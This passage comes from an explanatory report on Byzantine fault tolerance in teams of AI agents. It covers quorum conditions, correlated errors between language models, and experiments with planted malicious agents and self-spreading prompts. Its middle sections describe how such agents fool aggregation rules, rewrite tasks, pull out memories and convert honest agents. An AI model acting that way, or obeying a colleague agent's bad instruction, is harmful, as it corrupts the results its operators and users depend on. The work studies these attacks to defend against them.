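With *N* agents, at most *f* of them malicious, and a quorum of *q* approvals, the paper derives three conditions:

| Property | Condition | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety: no harmful change passes | *q* > *f* + *e* | Malicious agents supply up to *f* approvals and mistaken ones up to *e* |
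| Agreement: two conflicting changes never both pass | 2*q* − *N* > *f* | Any two quorums share at least one honest agent |
| Liveness: a good change can pass | *q* ≤ *N* − *f* − *u* | Malicious agents may stay silent, and *u* honest ones may be of no use |

If *e* and *u* are both zero, these conditions reduce to the classical requirement that fewer than a third of the agents be malicious. The agreement condition doesn't contain *e*, because a mistaken agent still signs only one of two conflicting changes. So shared mistakes don't split the group, and all the servers install the same harmful rule.

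Separating mistaken agents from malicious ones also reduces the number of agents needed. With *f* = 3 and *e* = 3, the classical requirement is 19 agents if a designer counts every mistaken agent as malicious, but ten can be enough under He and Yu's conditions.

### Ten agents, three of them malicious

For the company's group, *N* is 10 and *f* is 3, so agreement requires a quorum of at least seven. Liveness requires a quorum of at most 7 − *u*, so *u* must be zero. A single honest agent that times out could therefore block a good change. To tolerate one such agent, the company would need at least twelve agents in all.

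Suppose, generously, that *u* is zero. The result then depends on *e*:

| Honest agents that may wrongly approve (*e*) | Smallest quorum for safety | Smallest quorum for agreement | Largest quorum for liveness | Does any quorum work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 7 | 7 | Yes, seven |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 | Yes, seven |
| 4 | 8 | 7 | 7 | No |
| 6 | 10 | 7 | 7 | No |
| 7 | 11 | 7 | 7 | No |

If four honest agents are mistaken (*e* = 4), they and the three malicious agents make up a quorum of seven, and the harmful change passes. If all seven honest agents are copies that err together (*e* = 7), a safe quorum would need eleven votes, but there are only ten agents.

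More copies don't help, because each one adds a voter to the group and also a voter to the bloc that errs.

Whether agents share errors can determine whether any quorum works, as the earlier figures show. Suppose each of the seven honest agents wrongly approves 20 per cent of harmful proposals, and the company accepts a 5 per cent risk of exceeding its budget. If the errors are independent, *e* is 3 and a quorum of seven is just enough. If half of the error comes from a common cause, all seven err together 10 per cent of the time, so *e* is 7 and no quorum works. If the company accepted a 15 per cent risk instead, *e* would fall to 2 even with the common cause, and the quorum of seven would work again.

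He and Yu prove a more general version of the 10 per cent floor. If a family of copies is large enough to form a quorum on its own, the chance that a harmful change passes is at least the chance of an event that misleads the whole family. They also show that no rule based only on who voted and how they voted can guarantee that approved changes are valid. The system needs something more, such as a reliable check of the change itself, independent evidence about it or a justified limit on shared errors.

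The paper leaves the values of *e* and *u* to be measured and reports no measurements of them. Its hypothetical worked example has seven agents, one of them malicious. For seven clones of one model, it sets budgets of *e* = 5 and *u* = 2, so safety would require seven votes, but the system can count on only four. For a mixed group, it sets *e* = 2 and *u* = 1, and a quorum of five works.

To get real values, He and Yu would test a group on proposals whose validity is already known, and repeat the tests whenever a model, prompt or tool changes. They warn that a few hundred examples can't support a claim about one-in-a-million failures. A more serious problem is that the measured risk is normally an average over ordinary proposals, while an attacker can choose which proposal to submit. If the attacker knows which models the company uses, rare cases that fool all of them may come up much more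 often than in testing.

### Programs written by separate teams

Before there were language models, engineers had similar hopes for N-version programming, in which separate teams write their own versions of a program so that they won't all make the same mistake. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence in a 1986 experiment and found, as He and Yu recount, that separately produced versions can fail together.

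Copies of a language model are less independent than separately written programs, because they are all the same model. Even agents that run different models may read the same documents and use the same tools. He and Yu note that one poisoned or outdated source can mislead agents that would otherwise have reasoned differently.

### Asking one model many times

Randomness in a model's output can make its copies' errors more independent, but how much varies a great deal.

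In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), language models predicted how individual people would vote, five times for each person. Claude gave the same prediction all five times for more than 99 per cent of the people, and Llama did so for 84 to 90 per cent. For the group the models represented worst, five runs were not detectably better than one. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* reports correlations between 0.53 and 0.97 among answers from the same model. By its formula, ten such agents would be worth between 1.0 and 1.7 independent voters.

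Runs of the same model tend to make errors on the same questions, even though they draw their random numbers separately, because some questions are harder for the model than others. Suppose that, out of every ten proposals, a model has a 70 per cent chance of judging each of eight correctly and a 30 per cent chance for each of the other two. A single run is right on 62 per cent of proposals on average. A vote among very many runs is almost always right on the eight and almost always wrong on the two, so its accuracy is about 80 per cent. Voting therefore improves average accuracy, but it also makes errors on those two proposals almost certain, which an attacker could exploit. In general, as the number of runs grows, the accuracy of such a vote approaches the share of questions for which the model's most common answer is correct.

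Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested repeated voting directly. They asked five open-weight models yes-or-no questions from four sets, and collected 25 answers per question from each model. The sets covered factual questions (BoolQ), common sense, forecasts of events after the models' training, and expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The table compares the average accuracy of a single answer with that of the majority of 25:

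| Model | BoolQ, single answer | BoolQ, majority of 25 | Humanity's Last Exam, single answer | Humanity's Last Exam, majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 61.1% | 61.0% | 27.3% | 28.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74.0% | 79.9% | 10.1% | 11.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.1% | 80.0% | 11.7% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.8% | 77.0% | 28.2% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.9% | 69.9% | 21.4% | 20.2% |

Taking a majority vote among 25 runs used 25 times the compute, but the largest gain was 5.9 percentage points, and in half of the cases the majority did slightly worse. These differences are uncertain because the researchers used only 100 questions from BoolQ and 35 from the exam. Independent errors would still have had an unmistakable effect, since the majority of 25 independent runs would almost always be right if each run had an 80 per cent chance of answering each question correctly.

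Making the models' answers more random didn't help much. When Denisov-Blanch and colleagues raised the temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, from 0.7 to 1.0, the most common answer changed in only 2.9 per cent of cases. They also gave more weight to answers in which the model expressed more confidence, but this brought no consistent improvement because a model's stated confidence was a poor guide to whether it was right.

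### Asking different models

If copies of one model share its blind spots, the obvious defence is to use several models, which a later section considers. In the evidence so far, different models' errors overlap less than those of copies, but still a great deal.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) carried out the largest of these comparisons in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using existing records of multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. For every pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

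| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected if models guessed among the wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

On Hugging Face, every pair of models agreed more often than guessing would predict, and on Helm 97.5 per cent of pairs did. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two. A company that used both as reviewers would have mistaken them for independent checks.

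Other studies also found that models tend to choose the same wrong answers. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. Each of these questions had nine wrong answers, yet on seven of the questions at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when several models missed a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average.

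Turkmen and colleagues found higher correlations between models from the same company than between models from different companies. On their medical questions, correlations were about 0.7 to 0.8 within a model family and 0.4 to 0.5 between families. On a general-knowledge test, they were about 0.8 between OpenAI's models and 0.6 to 0.7 across families. When the models judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, the average correlation was 0.90.

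Some of this agreement may come from the questions rather than from similarity between the models. If one wrong answer is especially tempting, two unrelated models may both choose it, so agreeing more often than random guessing would predict is weak evidence that they are alike. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) sets out a stricter comparison, which uses the other models' answers to estimate how often two wrong answers to each question would coincide anyway. The company's vote comes out the same whether six agents approved a bad rule because they are alike or because the rule looks harmless, but the remedy differs. If the rule is misleading, a seventh model would probably approve it too.

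Denisov-Blanch and colleagues gave models 10,000 strings of random characters instead of questions and told them to choose A, B, C or D after each. There was nothing to know and no tempting mistake, but some pairs of models still made the same choices more often than chance would predict, with a kappa as high as 0.35. (Kappa is 0 when answers match only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always match.) Shared habits, such as a preference for a particular letter, might explain this. The result shows that shared knowledge isn't the only source of agreement, but it doesn't measure how much of the agreement on real questions comes from such habits.

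### Stronger models agree more when they are wrong

More accurate models make fewer errors, but Kim and colleagues found that the errors they do make are more alike. They estimated how often two models agree when both are wrong, based on the models' accuracy and whether the same company made both. On Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies agree on about 60 per cent of the questions they both get wrong. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, this rises to about 74 per cent. Coming from the same company adds only about 2 percentage points. On Hugging Face, the same increase in accuracy adds about 5 percentage points, which is less than the effect of sharing a company or a basic design.

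Kim and colleagues report that Goel and others, working at the same time with a different measure, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. The effect may be exaggerated, because strong models fail mainly on hard or misleading questions, where a tempting wrong answer is more likely. Mistakes in the answer key would also exaggerate it, since two strong models that both gave the right answer would count as sharing an error. The study covers only models released by mid-2025, so it can't show whether the trend has continued.

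The finding implies that adding another strong model brings less protection than its accuracy suggests. A group of weak models isn't necessarily safer, since strong models are wrong less often.

The same overlap affects agents that review one another's work. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading other models. This inflated the scores of models weaker than the grading model, because mistakes they shared with it were marked correct. The inflation was often larger for models from the same company as the grading model.

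### How much voting still helps

Voting still helps when errors are partly independent. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites a 2023 study in which Wang and others had a model solve each school mathematics problem in the GSM8K set several times and took the most common answer. This raised accuracy by 17.9 percentage points without changing the model. The 2025 paper attributes the gain to runs that went wrong at different places in their reasoning, and cites later work which found that the gain shrinks as the model's first answers become more accurate.

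Agreement between different models can do better still. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) had one strong model write twelve candidate answers to each question and compared ways of choosing among them. Choosing by agreement across several models beat taking the first model's most common answer on all seven benchmarks, by 0.5 to 20 points. The paper also measures a floor on the error rate, caused by mistakes the models share, and its formula predicts that floor to within about one point on average. A vote therefore removes the errors that agents make separately but leaves those they share, which is consistent with both the case for voting and the case against it.

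The gains look smaller when compared with the best single model. *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* tested groups of 20 voters on 1,500 medical cases and found the majority 1.8 points more accurate than the best model. Turkmen and colleagues chose their groups carefully and combined the answers with a more sophisticated method than majority voting. On medical questions, their best group of five had an error rate of 16.3 per cent, compared with about 17 per cent for the best model alone. On general knowledge, their best group of six had an error rate of 14.1 per cent, compared with about 15 per cent. Using all thirteen models raised the error rate to 17.1 per cent, largely because the method had too few examples to learn what each combination of thirteen answers meant.

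A plain vote can also be less accurate than the best single model. On questions about Colombian law, the majority of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 per cent of the time. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of questions, but counting votes didn't always identify it.

The company's vote is the kind that benefits least when agents make different mistakes, because all wrong votes in an approve-or-reject decision count for the same side. If four agents solve a mathematics problem correctly and six make six different errors, the correct answer still gets the most votes. But six agents that misread a database rule in six different ways will still all vote to approve.

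Extra attempts help more when something other than the agents can check them. If a program can test each proposed answer, only one of 25 attempts has to work. Even then, the attempts have to differ. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues collected 200 answers to each of 128 problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark. On the problems where a model's most common answer was wrong, that answer made up 65 to 87 per cent of all its wrong answers, depending on the model.

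## Experiments with malicious agents inside teams of AI agents

Agents that share a model can outvote a correct answer even without an attacker. Researchers have also put chosen numbers of malicious agents into teams and measured how often the teams fail. Some teams fail with one malicious agent in four, or two in ten, usually because their design doesn't let the honest majority decide the outcome. If the proofs about distributed systems carried over directly, a team would survive as long as malicious agents made up less than a third or a half of it.

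### Two malicious agents in a group of ten

*Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* tested teams in which a manager agent splits a task into parts and gives each part to a group of ten agents. The ten answer separately, and the manager combines their answers into one using an aggregation rule. Each team had four such groups with different roles, and the agents ran on a random mixture of six models. The researchers gave the teams 500 tasks from education, finance, healthcare, law and news. One AI model wrote the tasks and the correct answers, and a model from another company checked them.

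For each task, the researchers picked one group and made two of its ten agents malicious. The attacker controlled 20 per cent of that group and 5 per cent of all forty agents. The two malicious agents could coordinate, and the manager stayed honest. In some attacks the goal was any wrong final answer, and in others it was a particular false answer.

Before the attack, the attacker builds an imitation of the team and tests several false answers on it. It keeps the ones that come closest to working and rewrites them, for up to 15 rounds. In some of these answers, the attacker simply tells the manager that the answer is the solution, while in others it hides the falsehood in plausible reasoning. At best, the attacker knows the aggregation rule, the model behind the manager and what the honest agents answered. At worst, it has to guess all three.

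The attack succeeded up to 100 per cent of the time against existing aggregation rules when the attacker knew everything. When the manager simply summarised all ten answers, an attacker who knew none of the three things still made 61 per cent of the news answers wrong, and got the exact false answer it wanted in 49 per cent of cases.

The researchers also attacked the rule from *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, in which the highest-scoring answer wins. The rule assumes an honest majority both among the agents that answer and among the evaluators that score their answers. The experiment met both assumptions, since eight of the ten agents were honest and the attacker controlled no evaluators. The final answer was still wrong on 90 to 94 per cent of tasks, depending on the subject, when the attacker knew everything, and on 47 to 54 per cent when it knew nothing.

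The honest majority didn't help because the rule didn't count how many agents agreed. If evaluators score each answer separately, eight honest answers get no credit for agreeing with one another, and a single answer that is more convincing beats them all. A summary draws on all ten answers, but a language model writes it, and a well-crafted answer can sway that model.

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, an earlier paper by Zheng, Chen and colleagues, proposed choosing among answers by how confident the agents are. It reported that this method worked even when six in seven agents (85.7 per cent) were faulty, which is far beyond any classical limit. But in the newer tests, two malicious agents in ten defeated the two versions of the method 94 and 83 per cent of the time, even though the attacker had practised against the other version each time. A confidence score doesn't depend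 on how many agents agree, which helps explain both results, since two faulty agents that seem certain can do more harm than six that seem unsure.

When the researchers enlarged the groups from five agents to twenty, keeping 20 per cent malicious, the attack succeeded only slightly less often. With a single agent per group, it always succeeded if that agent was malicious.

### Choosing the answer that most others resemble

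The same researchers propose a rule called SecMAS, under which the majority does matter. It converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the answer's meaning. It then compares every pair of answers by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite.

If a group has *m* agents, of which at most *f* are malicious, an answer's score is the sum of its similarities to the *m* − *f* − 2 answers closest to it:

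$$S(r_k) = \sum_{l \in N_k} \cos(e_k, e_l).$$

Here *e* is an answer's embedding and *N*ₖ is the set of closest answers. The rule selects the answer with the highest score. It adapts a rule that Blanchard and others published in 2017 for combining numerical updates in machine learning.

With ten agents and *f* = 2, an answer's score is the sum of its similarities to its six closest neighbours. Suppose the eight honest answers have a similarity of 0.9 to one another, and the two malicious agents submit identical answers with a similarity of 0.5 to the honest ones. An honest answer scores 6 × 0.9 = 5.4. A malicious answer's six closest neighbours are the other malicious answer and five honest ones, so it scores only 1 + 5 × 0.5 = 3.5 and is not chosen.

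The margin shrinks as the malicious share grows. With four malicious agents and *f* = 4, each answer's score counts four neighbours, and the honest answers win by only 3.6 to 3.5. With five malicious agents, each malicious answer is identical to four others and scores 4, so the attacker wins.

In the tests, SecMAS kept the attack's success rate between 0 and 2 per cent in every subject, even when the attacker knew the rule and had practised against it. The rate stayed very low when three in ten agents were malicious. Without an attack, teams using SecMAS answered about as well as teams using the other rules.

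However, the operator has to supply *f*. When the researchers set it to 1 but made two agents malicious, SecMAS became vulnerable. With *f* = 1, the rule leaves out two of the other answers when it scores each one. The proof requires at least one of those two to be honest, but two malicious agents could have written both. The researchers suggest setting *f* just below half of the group (4 in a group of ten), since a higher setting barely affected the quality of the answers. This protects against misjudging the number of malicious agents only if they are a minority.

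### What the guarantee depends on

The proof behind SecMAS assumes that most agents are benign and that their answers cluster around the correct one. It shows that the winning answer, which may come from a malicious agent, is probably close to the truth.

In the example with four malicious agents, the attacker could raise its answer's similarity to the honest ones from 0.5 to 0.7. It would then score 3.7 and win, but it would also have moved towards the honest answers. The theorem puts a limit on how far away a winner can be. With a probability greater than

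$$1 - m\,e^{-\varepsilon^2/2\sigma^2},$$

the winner's similarity to the correct answer is more than

$$1 - C^2\varepsilon, \qquad C = 1 + 2\sqrt{\frac{m-f-2}{m-2f-1}}.$$

Here ε (epsilon) is how far an honest answer may be from the correct one, and σ (sigma) describes how widely honest answers vary. For ten agents, *C*² is about 10 when *f* is 2 and 25 when *f* is 4. With two malicious agents, guaranteeing a similarity of 0.9 therefore requires every honest answer to have a similarity of about 0.99 to the correct one.

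Real answers are probably nowhere near that close. Without any attack, the teams' final answers averaged a similarity of about 0.78 to the correct ones (the researchers report this as 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1). If single agents' answers are about as close, ε is at least 0.22 and the guaranteed similarity falls below −1, the lowest possible value, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The attacks' low success rates in the tests are good evidence for SecMAS, but the theorem doesn't explain them.

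The false answers in these tests were also easy to tell apart from the true ones. The teams' ordinary answers had a similarity of only about 0.3 to the answers the attackers wanted. Suppose the company from earlier sections asks its ten agents to write a database rule rather than vote on one. A dangerous rule might differ from a safe one by a single network address, so their embeddings could be almost identical. A malicious agent that submitted the dangerous rule would then look like part of the honest majority.

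The researchers acknowledge that stronger attacks may succeed when honest answers vary a lot in quality. The clustering premise also fails if honest agents make the same error, because SecMAS will then choose the wrong answer they cluster around.

### Teams that pass work along

Many teams never compare several answers to the same question. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) studies teams in which each agent does the part of a task it can handle and passes the rest to another agent of its choice. Nobody oversees the whole process, and the agent that finishes the work sends the answer to the user.

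Their teams had four agents, one of them malicious. Each agent held some of the information needed for a task, so no agent could solve it alone. The researchers ran 20 tasks five times each, and the stronger of the two models they used solved 91 per cent of them when every agent was honest. The table covers the tasks that this model's team normally solved, and only the runs in which the task reached the malicious agent, which was about 70 per cent of them:

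| What the malicious agent did | Tasks that failed |
|---|---|
| Returned a wrong answer to the user | 100% |
| Rewrote the task for the agents after it | 100% |
| Told an honest agent to return a wrong answer | 86% |
| Passed on a false intermediate result | 46% |
| Altered the record of completed work | 43% |

Three quarters of the agents were honest, but each task depended on every agent it passed through. The honest agents sometimes prevented a failure, for example when one recognised that it had been told to give a wrong answer and gave the right one. All the failure rates were at least as high with the weaker model.

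A malicious agent could also pad the task with useless text, which multiplied the amount of text the team had to read by 7.7. It could appoint itself coordinator and route all work through itself, which made tasks take up to 3.2 times as long. It could also extract up to 94 per cent of the relevant memories from an honest agent by asking about its earlier work.

To catch the culprit afterwards, Laws and colleagues have each agent sign its messages and include a hash of the previous message, as each Bitcoin block contains the hash of the one before, so that nobody can alter the record undetected. A trusted auditor checks the signatures and then has a language model read the record for suspicious behaviour. Signing messages and checking signatures take negligible time compared with running the models.

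The auditor's list of suspects included the malicious agent 98 per cent of the time. But the auditor assumes that an attack has happened and that at most one agent is responsible, so the experiment doesn't measure how often it would accuse an agent after an innocent failure. When the evidence points to a message between two agents, the auditor lists both, so an honest agent is suspected along with the malicious one. False intermediate results were the hardest to trace, with the attacker on the list 83 per cent of the time.

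The study also assumes that malicious agents don't collude. The traitors in the Byzantine generals problem can collude, and an attacker who has placed two agents in a team would have little reason not to coordinate them. The auditor's instructions allow for only one culprit, so they would be wrong in that case.

### Does the shape of the team matter?

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, compared a chain of agents, a flat group whose members talked as equals, and a hierarchy in which one agent directed two others that also talked to each other. The tasks included writing code and solving mathematics problems. Faulty agents reduced the hierarchy's performance by 5.5 per cent, compared with 10.5 and 23.7 per cent for the other two arrangements.

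A plausible explanation is that the hierarchy gives agents more chances to notice each other's mistakes, whereas an error in a chain goes straight to the next agent. But a hierarchy also depends on the agent at the top. The manager in the SecMAS experiments was always honest, and an attacker who took it over could ignore all ten answers and write its own.

Another option is for the team to plan jointly. Laws and colleagues note that such teams resist malicious agents better, because no single agent controls how the work is divided, but that the discussion takes a lot of time and computation. An honest majority therefore adds to running costs, because the company has to pay for several agents to do or discuss the same work, whereas in a chain each part would be done once.

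### One validator that always says no

A team can also give each member a veto. *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (Prifti, De Meo and Provetti, 2026) sets out rules for software development in which validators must check an AI agent's work before it goes ahead. Each validator can pass the work, issue a warning or block it, and a single block stops the work from going ahead. The researchers then simulated five validators and varied the number compromised from zero to five. A program generated the verdicts at random, without using language models, and honest validators were right 70 per cent of the time.

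In the first test, the compromised validators approved everything. When all five validators had to approve, bad work got through less than 1 per cent of the time with up to two of them compromised, 2.2 per cent with three and 14.8 per cent with four. When three approvals were enough, the rate was already 2.2 per cent with two compromised validators.

These figures rely on the honest validators making their mistakes independently. With four validators compromised, one honest validator remains, and it wrongly passes bad work 14.8 per cent of the time. With three compromised, bad work passes only if both honest validators are wrong, which happens 2.2 per cent of the time (14.8 per cent of 14.8 per cent). If the honest validators were copies that always made the same mistakes, bad work would pass 14.8 per cent of the time even with no validators compromised.

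The researchers then made the compromised validators block everything. A single one stopped all good work, whichever voting rule applied. Prifti and colleagues defend the veto by arguing that the failure is visible, since the log records which validator blocked the work and a person can settle the matter. This is reasonable if blocks are rare, but an attacker can keep blocking work until somebody removes the compromised validator, whose objections may look much like those of a cautious honest one.

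The quorum of seven from earlier sections avoids this problem but gives less protection than a unanimity rule. Under unanimity, one honest agent that spots the danger can stop a harmful change even if the other nine are malicious.

### Agents that fail to agree at all

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of language-model agents to settle on a single number by exchanging messages. The agents had no reason to prefer one number over another, yet the groups didn't reliably reach a valid agreement even when every agent was honest. Larger groups did worse, and a few malicious agents reduced success further. Most groups that failed ran out of time or stopped converging, and attackers seldom got a group to accept a corrupted value.

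The company can avoid most of this by leaving the agreement to ordinary software, as suggested in the section on distributed systems. If the agents have to negotiate the outcome in conversation, the mathematical limits of a third and a half are little help in predicting whether they will succeed.

### When honest agents change sides

All of these experiments fix the number of malicious agents at the start, but an infectious prompt can raise it.

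Suppose an attacker controls one of the company's ten agents. That agent sends an infectious prompt to four others, and two of them comply. Each of those two also messages four agents and converts two. If they convert different agents, the number of malicious agents goes from one to three to seven, which gives the attacker the seven votes needed to pass any change.

Whether the outbreak spreads depends on *R*, the average number of other agents that each newly converted agent converts, which is 2 in the example. If *R* is above 1, the outbreak tends to grow until it runs out of targets. If *R* is below 1, it dies out after converting about 1/(1 − *R*) agents in total, counting the first. A filter that stopped 40 per cent of the messages in the example would lower *R* to 1.2, so the prompt would still spread. One that stopped 60 per cent would lower *R* to 0.8, and the outbreak would end after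 about five agents on average in a large network. Five converted agents would hardly matter among 10,000, but they would be too many for a group of ten that can tolerate only three.

In 2024, Gu, Zheng and colleagues demonstrated this kind of spread in *Agent Smith*. They simulated up to a million agents that could process images and chatted in random pairs. The researchers altered an image so that it made an agent behave harmfully and share the image in later chats. Placing the image in the memory of one randomly chosen agent was enough to start an outbreak.

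Their model of the spread also shows what a defence has to achieve. In each round, half of the agents ask questions and half answer, and the image passes only from the one asking to the one answering. If a share *p* of the agents is infected, the share in the next round is

$$p_{t+1} = p_t + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta\, p_t(1-p_t) - \gamma\, p_t,$$

where β (beta) is the chance that an infected agent infects a healthy partner and γ (gamma) is the chance that an infected agent recovers. The outbreak dies out if β is no more than 2γ. Otherwise the infected share settles at 1 − 2γ/β.

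For example, with β = 0.8, γ = 0.1 and 1 per cent of agents infected at the start, the formula gives an infected share that passes a third after 16 rounds and a half after 19, and eventually settles at 75 per cent. A defence that both halved the chance of infection and doubled the chance of recovery would make β equal to 2γ, and the outbreak would slowly die out, though neither change would be enough by itself.

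Lee and Tiwari (2024) showed in *Prompt Infection* that malicious text can spread in the same way, with an instruction copying itself from one language-model agent to the next. They tested a defence that labels messages from other agents, so that the receiving agent is less likely to mistake them for commands from its user. Combined with other safeguards, the labels greatly reduced the spread.

Defences of this kind can make agents less cooperative. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski et al., 2025) simulated a team in which an attacker had compromised one agent and used it to corrupt the others. It tested two defences, general safety instructions and "vaccinating" the agents with false memories of having handled malicious requests safely. Both reduced the spread, but they also tended to make the agents cooperate less well. In the company's vote, a quorum of seven needs every honest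 vote when three agents are malicious, and an honest agent that has become suspicious of everything may reject good changes or fail to respond.

Newer models still have this problem. In the experiment by Laws and colleagues, honest agents usually obeyed when a malicious colleague told them to return a wrong answer, and the task then failed 86 per cent of the time with the stronger model. The instruction didn't copy itself, so this figure doesn't measure *R*, but it suggests that the first step of an infection, getting an honest agent to act on a colleague's bad instruction, is still easy in a team without defences. Some models do resist particular requests. The stronger model revealed almost none of its standing instructions when a malicious agent asked for them, although it freely revealed its memories.

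### From a laboratory team to an open network

Small experiments are a good way to find designs that fail. If two malicious agents in ten can control a team's answer in a test, an operator has no reason to expect better on an open network, where attackers have more time to prepare. Success in a test is weaker evidence of how a design will perform on an open network, because the experimenter guarantees conditions that the network doesn't.

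SecMAS needs an upper limit on the number of malicious agents. Researchers know the true number in the laboratory because they chose it, but in an open network the attacker chooses it and can add more agents wherever registration is cheap. None of these experiments weights an agent's answer by the computation behind it, so they don't show whether doing so would limit such an attacker.

Even if a known limit holds for the share of malicious agents in the whole network, small groups within it can exceed that limit. Suppose 30 per cent of the agents in a very large network are malicious, and a manager draws ten at random for each part of a task. On average, three of the ten will be malicious, a number SecMAS handled well in the tests. But by chance, about 15 per cent of the groups will contain five or more, and no setting of *f* protects those groups. If a task has five parts, there is about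 a 56 per cent chance that at least one goes to such a group.

Larger groups reduce this risk quickly. With 100 agents in each group, malicious agents would make up half of a group in far fewer than one in a thousand draws, although each part of the task would take ten times as much computation. The draw also has to be random, because an attacker who can influence where its agents go needs only a small share of the network to control one group completely. In the SecMAS experiments, both malicious agents were in the same group.

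## What extra compute buys when attackers run the defenders' model

An attacker can bypass the company's vote by breaking in through a flaw in the database software, no matter how many of the ten agents are honest. An honest majority of compute helps against this only if defenders can use their extra compute to leave fewer flaws that attackers can exploit. Their success depends mostly on how thoroughly they search for flaws, and much less on whether they use more compute than the attacker.

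### Outspending the attacker

In his letter, Zuckerberg assumes that defenders with more compute will get more intelligence out of the same models and so will win. In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, Breunig (2026) similarly argues that to harden a system, its owners must spend more tokens looking for vulnerabilities than attackers will spend exploiting them. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and their number roughly measures computation. He compares this to Bitcoin mining, where success depends on paying for computation rather than on being clever.

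Breunig wrote just after the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had evaluated Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic, the model's developer, had given it only to makers of critical software because it was so good at hacking. One AISI test simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, which Breunig prices at $12,500, and no model showed diminishing returns within that budget.

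He sees one clear advantage for defenders. Companies that rely on the same open-source software can all pay to search it for flaws, and together they may secure it better than any of them could secure its own code. But he concedes that finding one in a popular package is also worth more to attackers, who will spend more to do it.

### One opening is enough

In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Ross Anderson makes the pessimistic case with an example about Windows 2000. He supposes that it has a million bugs, and that finding any particular one takes a billion hours of testing on average. Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and has 1,000 hours a year to find a way into a British Army computer. Brian, who has to stop him, benefits from 10 million hours of testing a year.

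In Ross Anderson's example, Paddy, the attacker, finds about one bug in a year. Brian, the defender, does 10,000 times as much testing and finds thousands, but he is safe only if they include Paddy's. Anderson puts the chance of that at 10 per cent, but his own figures give 1 per cent. Each bug takes a billion hours of testing to find on average, and Brian has done 10 million. He will therefore have found about 10,000 bugs, rather than the 100,000 stated in the paper, which overstates the defender's chance of being safe.

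Ross Anderson considers what might reduce the attacker's advantage. If only 1 per cent of the bugs affect security, Paddy needs a hundred helpers, but that is still far less effort than Brian needs. A better compiler (the program that turns source code into something a machine can run) might remove a whole class of bugs at once. Or the designers could make the security-critical part small enough to search completely, though he doubts that software companies would accept the inconvenience.

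### A model of the search

Suppose a piece of software has *K* flaws that an attacker could use. The defender searches first and fixes everything it finds, and then the attacker searches what is left. If all flaws are equally hard to find and both sides search at random, a defender who makes an effort *D* misses any given flaw with probability *e*^(−*D*). An attacker who makes an effort *A* finds a given remaining flaw with probability 1 − *e*^(−*A*). One unit of effort is therefore enough to find a particular flaw 63 per cent of the time. The attacker can expect to find

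$$K e^{-D}\left(1-e^{-A}\right)$$

usable flaws. If both sides run the same model equally efficiently, *D* and *A* are also proportional to the compute they spend. With 100 flaws, the results are:

| Defender's effort | Attacker's effort | Defender's share of the compute | Flaws the attacker expects to find | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 23 | Almost 100% |
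| 3 | 1 | 75% | 3.1 | 96% |
| 6 | 1 | 86% | 0.16 | 15% |
| 6 | 12 | 33% | 0.25 | 22% |

A defender with three quarters of the compute almost certainly leaves the attacker a way in. If the defender searches twice as thoroughly, there is about a four-in-five chance that no way in remains, even when the defender has only a third of the compute. The attacker in the last row used twelve times as much compute as the attacker in the row above but gained very little, because on average only 0.25 flaws were left to find.

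### When both sides spend more

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe ask what happens when attackers and defenders both increase their investment. They look at zero days, which are vulnerabilities that an attacker knows about but the software's developers and users do not. In their model, each side's discoveries rise in a straight line with effort until it has found all *N* flaws. If both sides make an effort *x*, the attacker finds *x* flaws and the defender has missed a proportion (*N* − *x*)/*N* of them, so the attacker has

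$$x \cdot \frac{N-x}{N}$$

zero days. With ten flaws, that is 0.9 when *x* is 1, 2.5 when *x* is 5, and none when *x* is 10. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. They find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, and illustrate it with a wall along a border. An attacker can walk around a wall that covers half of the border, so completing it gives the defender much more than twice the protection.

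Paddy and Brian's contest follows the same pattern. Suppose AI multiplies the testing that both of them can do by the same factor, so that Brian always does 10,000 times as much as Paddy:

| Testing by both sides, compared with the original example | Bugs Brian finds | Bugs Paddy finds and Brian misses |
|---|---|---|
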